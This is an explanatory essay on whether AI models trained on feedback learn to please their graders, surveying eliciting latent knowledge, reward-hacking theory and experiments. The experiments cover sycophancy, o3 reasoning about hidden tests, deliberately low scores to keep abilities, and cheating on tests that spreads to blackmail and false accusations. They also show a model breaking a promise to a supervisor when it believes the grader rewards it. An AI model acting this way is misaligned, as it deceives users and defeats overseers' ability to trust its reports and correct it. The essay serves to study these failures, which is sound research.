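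In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of it, the predictor, takes a proposed plan and predicts what the security camera will show. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted footage, and the AI searches for plans they would approve of. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so a plan that replaced the diamond with a fake could look as good to them on camera as one that protected it. Yet the predictor must have represented the swap somehow to predict the footage.

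The researchers ask how to train a further part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The obvious method is to train it on simple situations where people know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
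- The human simulator looks at the plan and the predicted footage and works out what a person would conclude from them.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers as long as people can tell what happened. If a thief steals the diamond but makes the camera show it still in place, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

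This is confounded training, but the usual remedy of adding disambiguating examples fails. Those examples are the situations that people misjudge, so people would label them wrongly and reward the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues note that the human simulator is in a sense the correct model of how the labels were produced.

### Twenty mistakes in a thousand

Suppose a grader marks 1,000 episodes and gets 20 of them wrong. An agent that always pursues the intended goal gets an average reward of 0.98, because it goes unrewarded in those 20, while an agent that always does what the grader will approve of gets 1.00. In the mixture model of Barzdukas and colleagues, the evaluator-pleasing policy eventually takes over from any starting share above zero, because it earns the most reward.

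Let w be that policy's share, and let the intended policy have the rest. The average reward is then 0.98 + 0.02w. Under ordinary gradient ascent, the log ratio of the evaluator-pleasing share to the intended one grows at a rate of

w × 0.02(1 − w) + (1 − w) × 0.02w = 0.04w(1 − w),

which is tiny when w is small. Under natural gradient ascent, the rate is always 0.02. The table gives the training time until the two shares are equal, in the same arbitrary units as the earlier examples.

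| Starting share of the evaluator-pleasing policy | Ordinary gradient ascent | Natural gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 120 | 55 |
| 1% | 2,700 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 25,000 | 350 |
| One in a million | 25 million | 690 |

A low starting share protects much better under ordinary gradient ascent than under natural gradient ascent. Short training helps under both. After 100 units of training, a policy that started at 1% has reached 1.04% under ordinary gradient ascent and about 7% under natural gradient ascent.

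If the grader makes no mistakes, both policies earn 1.00 and their shares stay where they started. While an agent is still learning the task, however, ordinary gradient ascent enlarges the lead of whichever policy is ahead. This can protect the intended goal even when the grader errs. An intended policy that starts ahead can extend its lead at first, and its rival may overtake it only long after the average reward has levelled off. The earlier CoinRun calculation showed the same pattern with the roles reversed.

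The bound from Abdel Sadek and colleagues also applies to the intended goal here. An agent that pursues the intended goal scores only 0.02 below the best possible average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best could still produce such an agent.

These calculations assume that both policies exist from the start. A real network might have no evaluator-pleasing policy at first and develop one later, and nobody knows how to measure that policy's starting share in a pretrained model. Graders may also get far more than 2% of their judgements wrong on difficult tasks, which would make the evaluator-pleasing policy take over proportionally faster.

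If an agent exploits errors its grader makes during training, the failure is reward misspecification. The failure is goal misgeneralization only if the grader was right throughout training and the agent later seeks its approval in cases where the grader is wrong.

### Which mistakes matter

The example assumed that the agent could predict all 20 mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* separates systematic mistakes, which an agent can learn, from noisy ones, which it can't. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the grader's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth.

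Suppose the 1,000 episodes are yes-or-no questions. If the 20 mistakes fall at random, the grader is right 98% of the time on every kind of question, so the true answer is always the one most likely to be rewarded. The honest policy and the evaluator-pleasing policy then both earn 0.98, and training gives neither an advantage. Now suppose all 20 mistakes fall among 25 questions of a recognisable kind. The wrong answer is rewarded on 20 of those questions and the right answer on only 5, so the evaluator-pleasing policy earns 0.995 overall and the honest one 0.98. If the 20 mistakes were spread over 50 questions of that kind, the grader would be right on 30 of them, and the true answer would again be the better choice.

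The paper proves that if the grader makes learnable mistakes in training, any agent with optimal training performance must give the answers the grader expects, even when the agent believes something else. The theorem covers agents whose answers affect only their reward, so it fits question answering better than robot control. A slightly suboptimal agent could still be honest.

The more an agent knows, the more of its evaluator's mistakes it can learn to predict. For example, if a human grader makes more mistakes late in the day because they are tired, an agent that can tell the time can learn this pattern, while the mistakes look like noise to an agent that can't.

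Correcting grading mistakes reduces the incentive to exploit them but can also change which policy scores highest. Suppose the graders recheck their work and correct 15 of the 20 mistakes. The honest policy now earns 0.995, while a policy that still gives the old wrong answers on all 20 earns only 0.985. But a policy that is honest on the corrected 15 and exploits the remaining 5 earns 1.00. Ngo and colleagues warn of this effect when they argue that penalising misbehaviour rewards subtler misbehaviour. Supervisors would see fewer bad answers and would find it hard to tell whether the agent had become more honest or just more selective about which mistakes to exploit.

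Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic that the damage from errors can be reduced if training already favours honesty. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, they estimate that an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that an alternative is better, and training another AI to point out ways the person could be wrong. In the example, if these warnings led graders to withhold judgement on 18 of the 20 episodes they would have misjudged, the evaluator-pleasing policy's advantage would fall from 0.02 to about 0.002.

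### When the grader is right throughout training

Perfect grading doesn't remove the ambiguity between being correct and agreeing with the evaluator. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Every label is right, but the training set contains only code that the engineer can judge. An agent that says whether the code is correct therefore earns the same reward in training as one that says what the engineer would say. The two would give different answers on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

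The paper applies its lemma on ambiguous training to agents that simulate their grader. If the grader is always right in training but makes mistakes elsewhere, and the training method does not favour any one of the agents that perform equally well in training, it may produce an agent that simulates the grader. Under these assumptions, no choice of behaviour-based feedback can rule this out.

Pretraining could break the assumption of indifference, since an agent that already leans towards the intended goal may keep it when the grading gives no reason to change. Neither the lemma nor the theorem gives a probability. The theorem also does not cover training that uses evidence from inside the network as well as the agent's answers.

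### Does more knowledge make honesty harder to learn?

Christiano and colleagues argue that as a predictor becomes more sophisticated, honesty could stop being the simpler policy. The honest policy, the direct translator, may be simpler at first because it only has to look up an answer, while the human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. That reasoning stays equally complicated as the predictor improves, but the translator may get longer. If a predictor represented a room as atoms, for instance, the translator would need an elaborate rule to count the people in it.

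One example is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The predictor tracks individual cells, while the people in the example see only the number of live cells in each region and think in terms of a few kinds of moving object. An honest translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The rules people use to predict objects grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, simulating a person takes less code than translating honestly.

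A limit on computing time might restore the advantage of honesty, because the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. The researchers find this more promising but still see how it could fail. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if no one can notice. Once the camera is compromised, people will think the diamond is safe whether or not it is stolen. A reporter that answers according to what people will believe can therefore finish sooner than the direct translator, because it doesn't need the predictor to compute whether the theft takes place.

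The predictor may also contain a detailed model of people, because people are part of the world it predicts. A reporter could reuse that model to simulate the grader with little extra computation. Christiano and colleagues don't regard this as the main difficulty, since a reporter could learn to simulate people even if the predictor didn't model them.

These are worst-case arguments, so the researchers reject a training method if it would fail in any plausible case they can construct, however unlikely. A model pretrained on human writing may represent diamonds, theft and safety much as people do, which would make its concepts simpler to translate into ours. More knowledge could therefore make honesty easier in familiar subjects and harder in ones where the model's concepts have diverged from ours. For ordinary use, the researchers would train several reporters by different methods and treat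 a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering.

### Understanding the goal before pursuing one

Pretraining might also give the agent a clear idea of the intended goal before it starts pursuing goals. When fine-tuning starts, a language model already has concepts of following directions and acting ethically, and developers can tell it what they want. Training would then not have to instill a proxy goal first and replace it later.

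This is a good argument against one form of deception, in which a model with an unrelated long-term goal behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. Such a model needs a goal that extends beyond the current episode and enough situational awareness to see why behaving well in training would help. Gradient descent improves performance in small steps, and a slightly longer-term goal does not help with that unless the model already understands its situation. If the model understands the intended goal before it has both a long-term goal and situational awareness, training can correct its goal with examples where the current goal and the intended one call for different behavior.

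The argument is much weaker against the evaluator proxy, because an agent can want a good grade for the present episode without having any long-term goal. The correction also depends on correct grading. Where the intended goal and the grader's approval call for different behaviour, a mistaken grader rewards the agent for choosing approval. Understanding the intended goal perfectly would even help such an agent see where the two differ.

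A related claim is that pretraining makes helpful intentions more available than modelling the grader, which the table represents as a low starting share for the evaluator-pleasing policy. This is plausible because text about people trying to help is common, and an ordinary answer to a question requires no thought about who will grade it. But human writing also contains a lot of flattery, exam technique and advice on impressing employers. Once a model understands its training, "produce whatever gets a high rating" is also a short instruction. And the charter documents of Baines and colleagues had much less influence when reinforcement learning followed them, so an early advantage from pretraining may not last.

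### Can reward become the agent's goal?

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes the assumption that an agent trained with reward will learn to value reward. In Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If an agent is rewarded for picking up trash, these are the computations for recognising trash, going to it and putting it away. Turner concludes that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake.

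This account is compatible with the third premise. In the mixture model, reward increases a policy's weight whether or not the policy involves wanting reward. Turner's point matters for what the policy contains. Training could not have strengthened approval-seeking if every success came from looking for trash. But if the agent sometimes succeeded by considering what its grader would like, training would strengthen that habit too. The agent would then have learned to seek approval, even if it had no interest in the number that the training algorithm receives.

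*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, reports a counterclaim by the writer Gwern that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward. It asks for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms do. Whether an agent optimizes for reward can depend on its design. PlaNet's planner, for example, chooses actions by their predicted reward, though its reward model may have learned to assign high reward to a proxy, such as a grader's approval.

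### What the different motives predict

Even if training selects behaviour that pleases the grader, the agent may not be aiming to please anyone. The behavioral selection model, which appeared in December 2025, treats training as a selection process and asks which patterns of thought lead to behaviour that gets those same patterns selected. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds:

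- Fitness-seekers want reward, or continued influence over the model's behaviour, for its own sake.
- Schemers want that influence as a means to long-term power, which they can use for some other goal.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to work in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that passes only the known tests.

All three can produce the same behaviour in training, including cheating wherever that raises their score, so a record of cheating doesn't reveal the motive. The difference matters for the fourth premise because a capable fitness-seeker would look for new ways to get a high score when its circumstances changed, while a kludge would be unlikely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently. The essay adds that the model leaves out important influences, especially an agent's own reflection on its goals, which might be the dominant one.

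Counterfactual tests could separate some of these motives. The predictions below follow from the descriptions above.

| What changes, with the task held fixed | Agent pursuing the intended goal | Agent seeking approval | Kludge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns that its grader holds a mistaken view | Gives the same answer | Adopts the grader's view | Changes its answer only if the cue resembles one from training |
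| The agent learns that nobody will grade the episode | Does the task as usual | Has no reason to do the task well | Mostly continues its habits |
| A new way appears to get a high score without doing the task | Ignores it | Uses it | Probably overlooks it |

A schemer is harder to detect because it could imitate the behaviour in any of the first three columns while it believed that doing so would help it later. It should act differently from an approval-seeker when it has a real chance to gain lasting power by accepting a lower score now. An agent might also doubt that an episode was ungraded, so unchanged behaviour in ungraded episodes is weak evidence of good intentions.

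Researchers could test the training argument more directly by training two groups of agents with graders that make the same number of mistakes, predictable for one group and random for the other. If the argument is right, agents whose graders make predictable mistakes should learn to please the grader more often, and the difference should grow with longer training. Repeating the test with different amounts of pretraining would address the main disagreement. More knowledgeable agents should stay honest at higher rates of predictable error if pretraining mainly strengthens the intended goal, but start exploiting the errors sooner if it mainly improves their understanding of the grader.

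## What do experiments on language models show about pleasing the evaluator?

There is stronger evidence that a language model has learned an evaluator proxy if it does what it thinks its grader wants in a situation unlike its training, especially where the designers want something else. It isn't enough that the model reasons about its grader, since that may not change what it does, or that it cheats on a test, since training may have rewarded that particular trick.

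Researchers can find out where a tendency to please the evaluator came from by comparing the same model before and after it trains on feedback. A tendency that is present before this training probably comes from pretraining. If it grows under one reward but not another, the reward caused the increase.

### Agreeing with the user

Chat assistants usually learn from people's ratings of their answers. An assistant that learns to please its raters may end up telling users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the user doubted its answer and asked whether it was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by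 up to 27%. The assistants also frequently went along with users who named the wrong author of a famous poem, even though each assistant could name the right author when asked.

Those assistants are long out of date, and all five had already trained on human feedback, so the tests don't show what caused the sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in the ratings. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences from Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a model of which answer people preferred:

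p(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ α_i φ_i), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here φ_i is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal, and α_i is the weight that raters seem to give the feature. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but no feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

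Training can amplify a small preference into a large effect. If agreement raises the probability that a response is preferred from 50% to 56%, its weight is ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24. Suppose a reward model learns that weight exactly, and developers train an assistant on it with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. The best policy then multiplies the odds of the sycophantic answer by e^(0.24/β). If β is 0.1, the odds rise elevenfold, and an assistant that started with 10% sycophantic answers ends up with 55%. But if the alternative answer is truthful and truthfulness has a weight of 0.30, the same training lowers the share of sycophantic answers from 10% to about 6%.

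The outcome therefore depends on which of several small preferences is largest in a given case. This may be why some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased when Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The same preference model selected more truthful answers when they gave it a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth, so it could apparently distinguish truthful answers but did not always score them higher.

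Changing only the reward is a cleaner test of its role in training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) did this for question answering and programming. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. With an imperfect reward, the models learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. The researchers then rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Evaluators of the programs became more confident, and their confidence matched the programs' quality more closely. The answers to questions came with unconvincing explanations, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. These results suggest that the imperfect reward taught the models to mislead people, and that a correct reward doesn't by itself make answers easy to check.

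### When agreement is the right answer

An assistant should agree with a user who is right, so counting every agreement as sycophancy overstates the problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and whether the assistant should have challenged it. Its verdicts matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples.

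They applied it to three collections of human preferences. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Collection | All pairs | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
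| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and in all three collections the two answers were most often equally agreeable. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, people preferred agreement more when the user had made a valid factual claim than an invalid moral one. Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers from competing models, showed the opposite pattern.

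When a user's claim is valid, a correct answer also agrees with the user, so a dataset full of valid claims can't separate correctness from agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that such a dataset could teach a model to associate agreement with reward, even though the raters preferred agreement for good reasons. Invalid claims separate the two, but raters in Chatbot Arena often preferred responses that agreed with them.

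Developers can also introduce sycophancy through the instructions they give an automated grader. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a grader favour sycophantic answers. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, using rewards from a grader whose instructions either emphasized or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the instructions that emphasized them. The reward must have caused the difference, since both training runs started from the same model. But the researchers had picked values they expected to increase sycophancy, and values picked at random increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

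Putting a profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect, without any training. It raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. The models may have tailored their answers to the information in the profile, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a past conversation with a different person also raised inappropriate agreement. A model might also agree without seeking approval, simply because people in its training text often agree with each other.

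### Reasoning about the grader

Models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence of the information they have about graders. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied part of the reinforcement learning that produced the reasoning model o3, before any safety training. They looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored when the scenario given to the model doesn't include those details. In one example, the model's reasoning included the question of whether hidden tests would catch its workaround for a requirement.

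Over the course of training, the model remarked more often during alignment tests that the task looked like an alignment test. Such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples, even though the training included no alignment tasks. The model never made these remarks in capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense increased in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, which also occurred in a task where the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often.

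Reinforcement learning made the model reason more about graders, but this does not show that their approval had become its goal. In one scenario, the model had to answer a survey about its plans and then give a safety board a copy of its answers. Over training, it reasoned more and more about what would be rewarded, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. Throughout training, the model also very rarely succeeded in exploiting the reward in its training environments.

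However, knowledge of graders can affect what agents do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents that went outside the limits of a security test seemed to focus mainly on how the test's scorer worked.

The effects of safety training on o3 varied by test. In a test that pressured the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another test, where the model learned that a high score would have unwelcome consequences, such as the loss of some of its abilities, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour (deliberately scoring low) rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a third test, an impossible programming task, metagaming barely changed.

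The first result may not be the success it appears to be, because Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't know whether the model stopped reasoning about its grader or only stopped writing that reasoning down. Its behaviour in the test would also look the same if it had learned to behave well only when it expected someone to check.

Tests of language models' internal activity suggest that they can represent a grader without mentioning it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's tests of its own models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Anthropic also suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's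 behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model had been using the representation to earn reward.

### Does one exploit lead to others?

A model that learns to exploit one faulty test might learn only that exploit, or it might learn to look for exploits in general. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. On all but one of the evaluations, the trained models exploited flaws in the task more often on average. The researchers suggest that the models may have practised similar exploits during training, which often includes programming tasks, or that even harmless reasoning training made them more likely to cheat. They also found it hard to tell whether the trained models reasoned more about exploits or only wrote down reasoning that the earlier models had left unstated.

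The effect of training on exploits also depends on the starting model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. The researchers fine-tuned models on some of the exploits and tested them on others. Models from the Qwen family used the unfamiliar exploits significantly more often than before, but only when explicitly asked to cheat. Models from the GPT-OSS family also did so without being asked. The Qwen models apparently became better at cheating without becoming more inclined to do it, a distinction that a test that always asked for cheating would have missed.

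In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether learning to cheat also leads to other kinds of misbehaviour, as earlier research at Anthropic had found. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into the code. The prompt hinted at both exploits. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly all the time.

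The researchers then gave the models tasks unrelated to programming tests. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system to monitor it. In another, it could falsely accuse a colleague of breaking the law, which would lead the firm to give its AI trading program a larger role. An automated auditor also questioned the models in 101 other scenarios. Misbehaviour rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to do so.

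Pleasing the grader is a poor explanation for this result, since no grader had rewarded blackmail or false accusations. Jose and Stastny think the models had learned from pretraining to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, so strengthening one also strengthened the rest. If so, the models' knowledge of the world made the effects of a faulty reward worse. A small network trained only on programs would not have learned this association.

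### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

Jose and Stastny prevented most of this spread by changing the prompt during training, a method called inoculation prompting. They told the models that their only goal was to pass the tests and that exploiting the tests counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The models still learned to cheat, but they misbehaved in the other tasks about as little as models that had never learned to cheat.

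The actions and the reward were the same with and without the new prompt, so the prompt must have changed what the model learned from them. One explanation is that the prompt made cheating a way to follow instructions, so training could reward it without strengthening a tendency to defy the designers. This is some of the best evidence that language can affect how a trained goal generalizes, but it comes from one model and one set of tasks. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, using other models, found no measurable benefit from the method.

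The researchers also tried to give the model the same message before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented exploits as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. Afterwards, the model spoke more favourably of exploiting rewards, defended this view in debate and approved more of its own exploits. But when it then learned to cheat, it misbehaved more in other tasks than models trained without the documents. Its average scores on ten measures of misbehaviour ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents.

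The two ranges don't overlap. There are 126 ways to divide nine scores into groups of four and five, and only one puts the four highest scores in the group of four. So if the documents had made no difference, a separation this complete in the observed direction would occur less than 1% of the time. In the blackmail test, some of the increase was present before reinforcement learning, but the overall pattern remained when the researchers left that test out.

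A second set of documents worked as intended. These documents described reward-exploiting models as favouring consequentialist ethics, in which actions are judged by their results. After a model trained on them learned to cheat, it gave consequentialist answers to moral questions more often. A model that was not trained on them showed no such change after learning to cheat.

Jose and Stastny conclude that documents on this scale can create a new association but can't reliably remove one formed in pretraining. The charter and profit documents of Baines and colleagues also succeeded at the easier task of creating an association, since the clerk presumably had no strong earlier one between assigning crews and either motive. The first set of documents contained about 200 million tokens, far fewer than pretraining uses, so a larger set might have had more effect. For now, designers can't assume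 that a model that expresses the right belief will generalize accordingly.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct test for an evaluator proxy is to change the model's belief about what its grader wants and see whether its behaviour changes. The easiest way to do this is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models may recognise this as a test. Højmark and colleagues found models that sided with the user because they thought a grader would reward that. The researchers therefore taught the belief through synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos. An earlier experiment used similar documents to teach a model what reward models prefer, and the model then acted on those preferences.

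A single belief would leave the result ambiguous. Suppose a model learns that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and starts using more of them. It might want to please the grader, or it might assume that users have the same taste. The researchers removed this ambiguity by setting the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred comprehensions and the developer preferred ordinary loops, and the other copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the gap is

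R(grader prefers comprehensions, developer prefers loops) − R(grader prefers loops, developer prefers comprehensions).

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader and −100 for one that always follows the developer. It is zero for a model that is influenced by neither, whatever style it normally uses.

The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please the user slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this partly to weak training and partly to the original model's preference for the grader.

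They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) of o3's reinforcement learning, again before safety training. They used three features of programming style and averaged the results over 14 sets of tasks. The model's preference for the grader over users, leadership or a fictional European law grew during training, while its preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short programming tasks but uncertain on some others.

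### When the grader rewards a broken promise

Programming style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences.

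| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. In one case, the late model's reasoning noted that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, and that the grader would run tests on its code. The model then broke the promise without telling the user. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

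The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Reinforcement learning may have already taught it to expect graders to reward a finished task, in which case documents saying so would have added nothing new. Documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour, but honesty that depends on this belief could disappear if the belief changes.

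The model's behaviour followed its belief about the grader even when, according to the documents, its developer wanted the opposite. This comes close to the definition of an evaluator proxy. A kludge of narrow habits would be unlikely to respond to a new belief in this way. The test can't show whether approval was the model's final goal or a means to another one, and the researchers' definition deliberately covers both.

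Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them on programming tasks. On list comprehensions, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

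### Did the reward cause it?

The increases during o3's training and in the two cheating models both suggest that reinforcement learning was the cause. They also fit the mixture model of Barzdukas and colleagues, in which training gives more weight to policies that earn above-average reward. But neither comparison starts from a model that has only been pretrained. The early o3 checkpoint had already had some reinforcement learning. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss-120b further before releasing it, so its 33-point gap could come from pretraining, that further training or both.

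The documents are another possible weakness, because Jose and Stastny found that a model can express a belief from such documents without generalizing as expected. Højmark and colleagues measured what the models did as well as what they said, and a model that failed to absorb the documents would normally show a smaller gap. A larger problem would arise if later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, because the gap would then grow even if the preference for the grader stayed constant. The small changes for the other pairs don't rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would show no gap however well it knew what each wanted. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others and concluded that none adequately accounted for the increase.

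Other limits are harder to check. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The researchers also had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean that the method failed.

All four o3 checkpoints came from before safety training. Repeating the measurement on the released model could help explain why that model almost never falsified records in the earlier test. If it started falsifying them again once it believed its grader rewarded this, safety training would have changed what it expected graders to reward without removing the proxy goal of pleasing the evaluator.
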